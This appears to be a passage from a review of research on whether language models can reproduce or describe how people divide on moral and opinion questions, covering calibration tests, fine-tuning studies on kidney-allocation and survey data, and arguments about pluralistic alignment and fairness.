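The contrast was even clearer in an artificial test without opinions. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs. When asked to describe the same distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. On some such tasks, the logit gap between the top two answers was more than 14, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

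Pavlovic and Poesio found the opposite with the older GPT-3.5, but the human annotators all agreed on many of the texts in that study. A model that always gives one answer does well on such items but badly on survey questions with five options where people disagree.

A distance of 0.22 is less impressive when people divide more evenly between the options. If 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% of people chose the five options, a guess of 20% for each would have a distance of only 0.15. The questions also came from published opinion polls rather than moral dilemmas. Jang and colleagues warn that the descriptions may be less accurate for populations that are poorly represented in the training data. A description of a population also doesn't include individuals' answers, so it cannot show whether people who choose A on one question tend to choose B on another.

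### Training on human answers

Jang and colleagues link the models' poor sampling to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo 2's developers released versions from every stage, and the average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three successive stages. Different training might therefore restore the spread that this training seems to remove.

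The usual training objective, cross-entropy, already rewards matching a divided population. If 70% of people choose A and the model gives A a probability of $q$, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39, because it gives only 1% to B, which 30% of people chose. Training on many people's decisions should therefore push the model towards the human split, if the training data include enough answers to similar questions.

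Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 3,960 kidney decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. They then tested the models on ten more decisions from each person. Training raised the share of decisions predicted correctly from 54–58% to 69–77%, or from 41–46% to 56–66% when people could also choose to flip a coin. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, did about as well as a simple decision tree or a small neural network trained on the same data.

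Before training, none of the models chose the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training made the models express indecision without teaching them when it was appropriate.

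This comparison is stricter than it looks because the prompts described the two patients but not the person choosing between them, so the model had no information about how often that person flipped coins. Suppose everyone flips a coin on 30% of decisions and nothing about the patients predicts which ones. If a model also flipped coins 30% of the time, 70% of its flips would fall on cases where the person chose a patient, and it would miss 70% of people's flips. A fairer test would compare how often people and the model flip coins on each pair of patients.

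*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* compares models' answer probabilities with human annotations on ambiguous moral anecdotes and on pairs of scenarios. Training brought three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters closer to the annotations, and Mistral 7B then performed about as well as GPT-4o. The much smaller and older BERT and RoBERTa still had better cross-entropy scores. A model doesn't seem to need to be large to learn how people divide on a familiar type of question.

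Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B on the share of people who chose each answer to a survey question, instead of on individual decisions. The Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on test questions, so the model had not just memorised the answers. These figures can't be compared with Jang's, which use a different measure. Related questions could have appeared in both sets, but when Jo trained the model on one topic and tested it on another, the match improved for all but one combination of topics. Training on politics, for example, helped with questions about trust in institutions.

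The training also made the survey model less accurate on general-knowledge questions in nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. A developer who trains a model to match moral disagreement would therefore need to check for other changes.

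### Whether a deployed model should vary

A model can reproduce human disagreement without being a good adviser. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values and describes three ways to do so. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A steerable model takes on whatever perspective it is asked to. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers together.

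Matching a population's distribution is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a community, but it is harder to defend when the answers affect people. If 70% of people would give a kidney to patient A, a model that matched them would choose patient B in about 30 of 100 identical cases, and nobody could give the patients a reason for the difference. Treating like cases alike is a basic part of fairness, and some evaluations of models use a similar standard. *SaGE* (2024), for example, measures moral consistency on the premise that a model should make the same decision in situations that mean the same thing.

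Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also point out that a developer has to choose which population to match, and that the model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them unless the developer excluded them.

Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model that always gives the same answer can make one view look authoritative and hide reasonable disagreement, which makes its recommendations harder to contest. But random sampling doesn't solve this, because a patient who receives one recommendation can't see the others the model might have given. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation has this limitation, since it assumes many runs, while a person who asks for advice often gets a single reply.

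A better argument for variation applies when many institutions use the same model. If every hospital relied on one model that always ranked the same kind of patient last, those patients would have the lowest priority everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that such uniformity can increase unfairness. Random answers would spread the low rankings across more kinds of patient, but steerable models could do so too. Each hospital could choose and publish the values its model applies and still treat its own patients consistently.

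When giving advice, a model can describe how people disagree instead of reproducing the disagreement by varying its answers. If a user asks whether to report a friend's fraud, the model could explain why many people would report it and why others would not. Every user would then see the same range of views, with no need for randomness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a suggestion that ordinary training may be compatible with this, because longer replies typically include a few different perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several perspectives by itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their views.

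The main danger is false balance, in which a view that hardly anyone holds appears as respectable as one that half the population shares. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that a model can roughly estimate that support on familiar survey topics, with about a fifth of the answers in the wrong place.

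Even with a balanced explanation, a hospital still has to decide who gets the kidney. It could follow the majority, apply a published principle or, if the claims are equally strong, hold a lottery. In an open lottery, the patients would at least know that chance had decided, which they would not know if the randomness came from a model's temperature setting.
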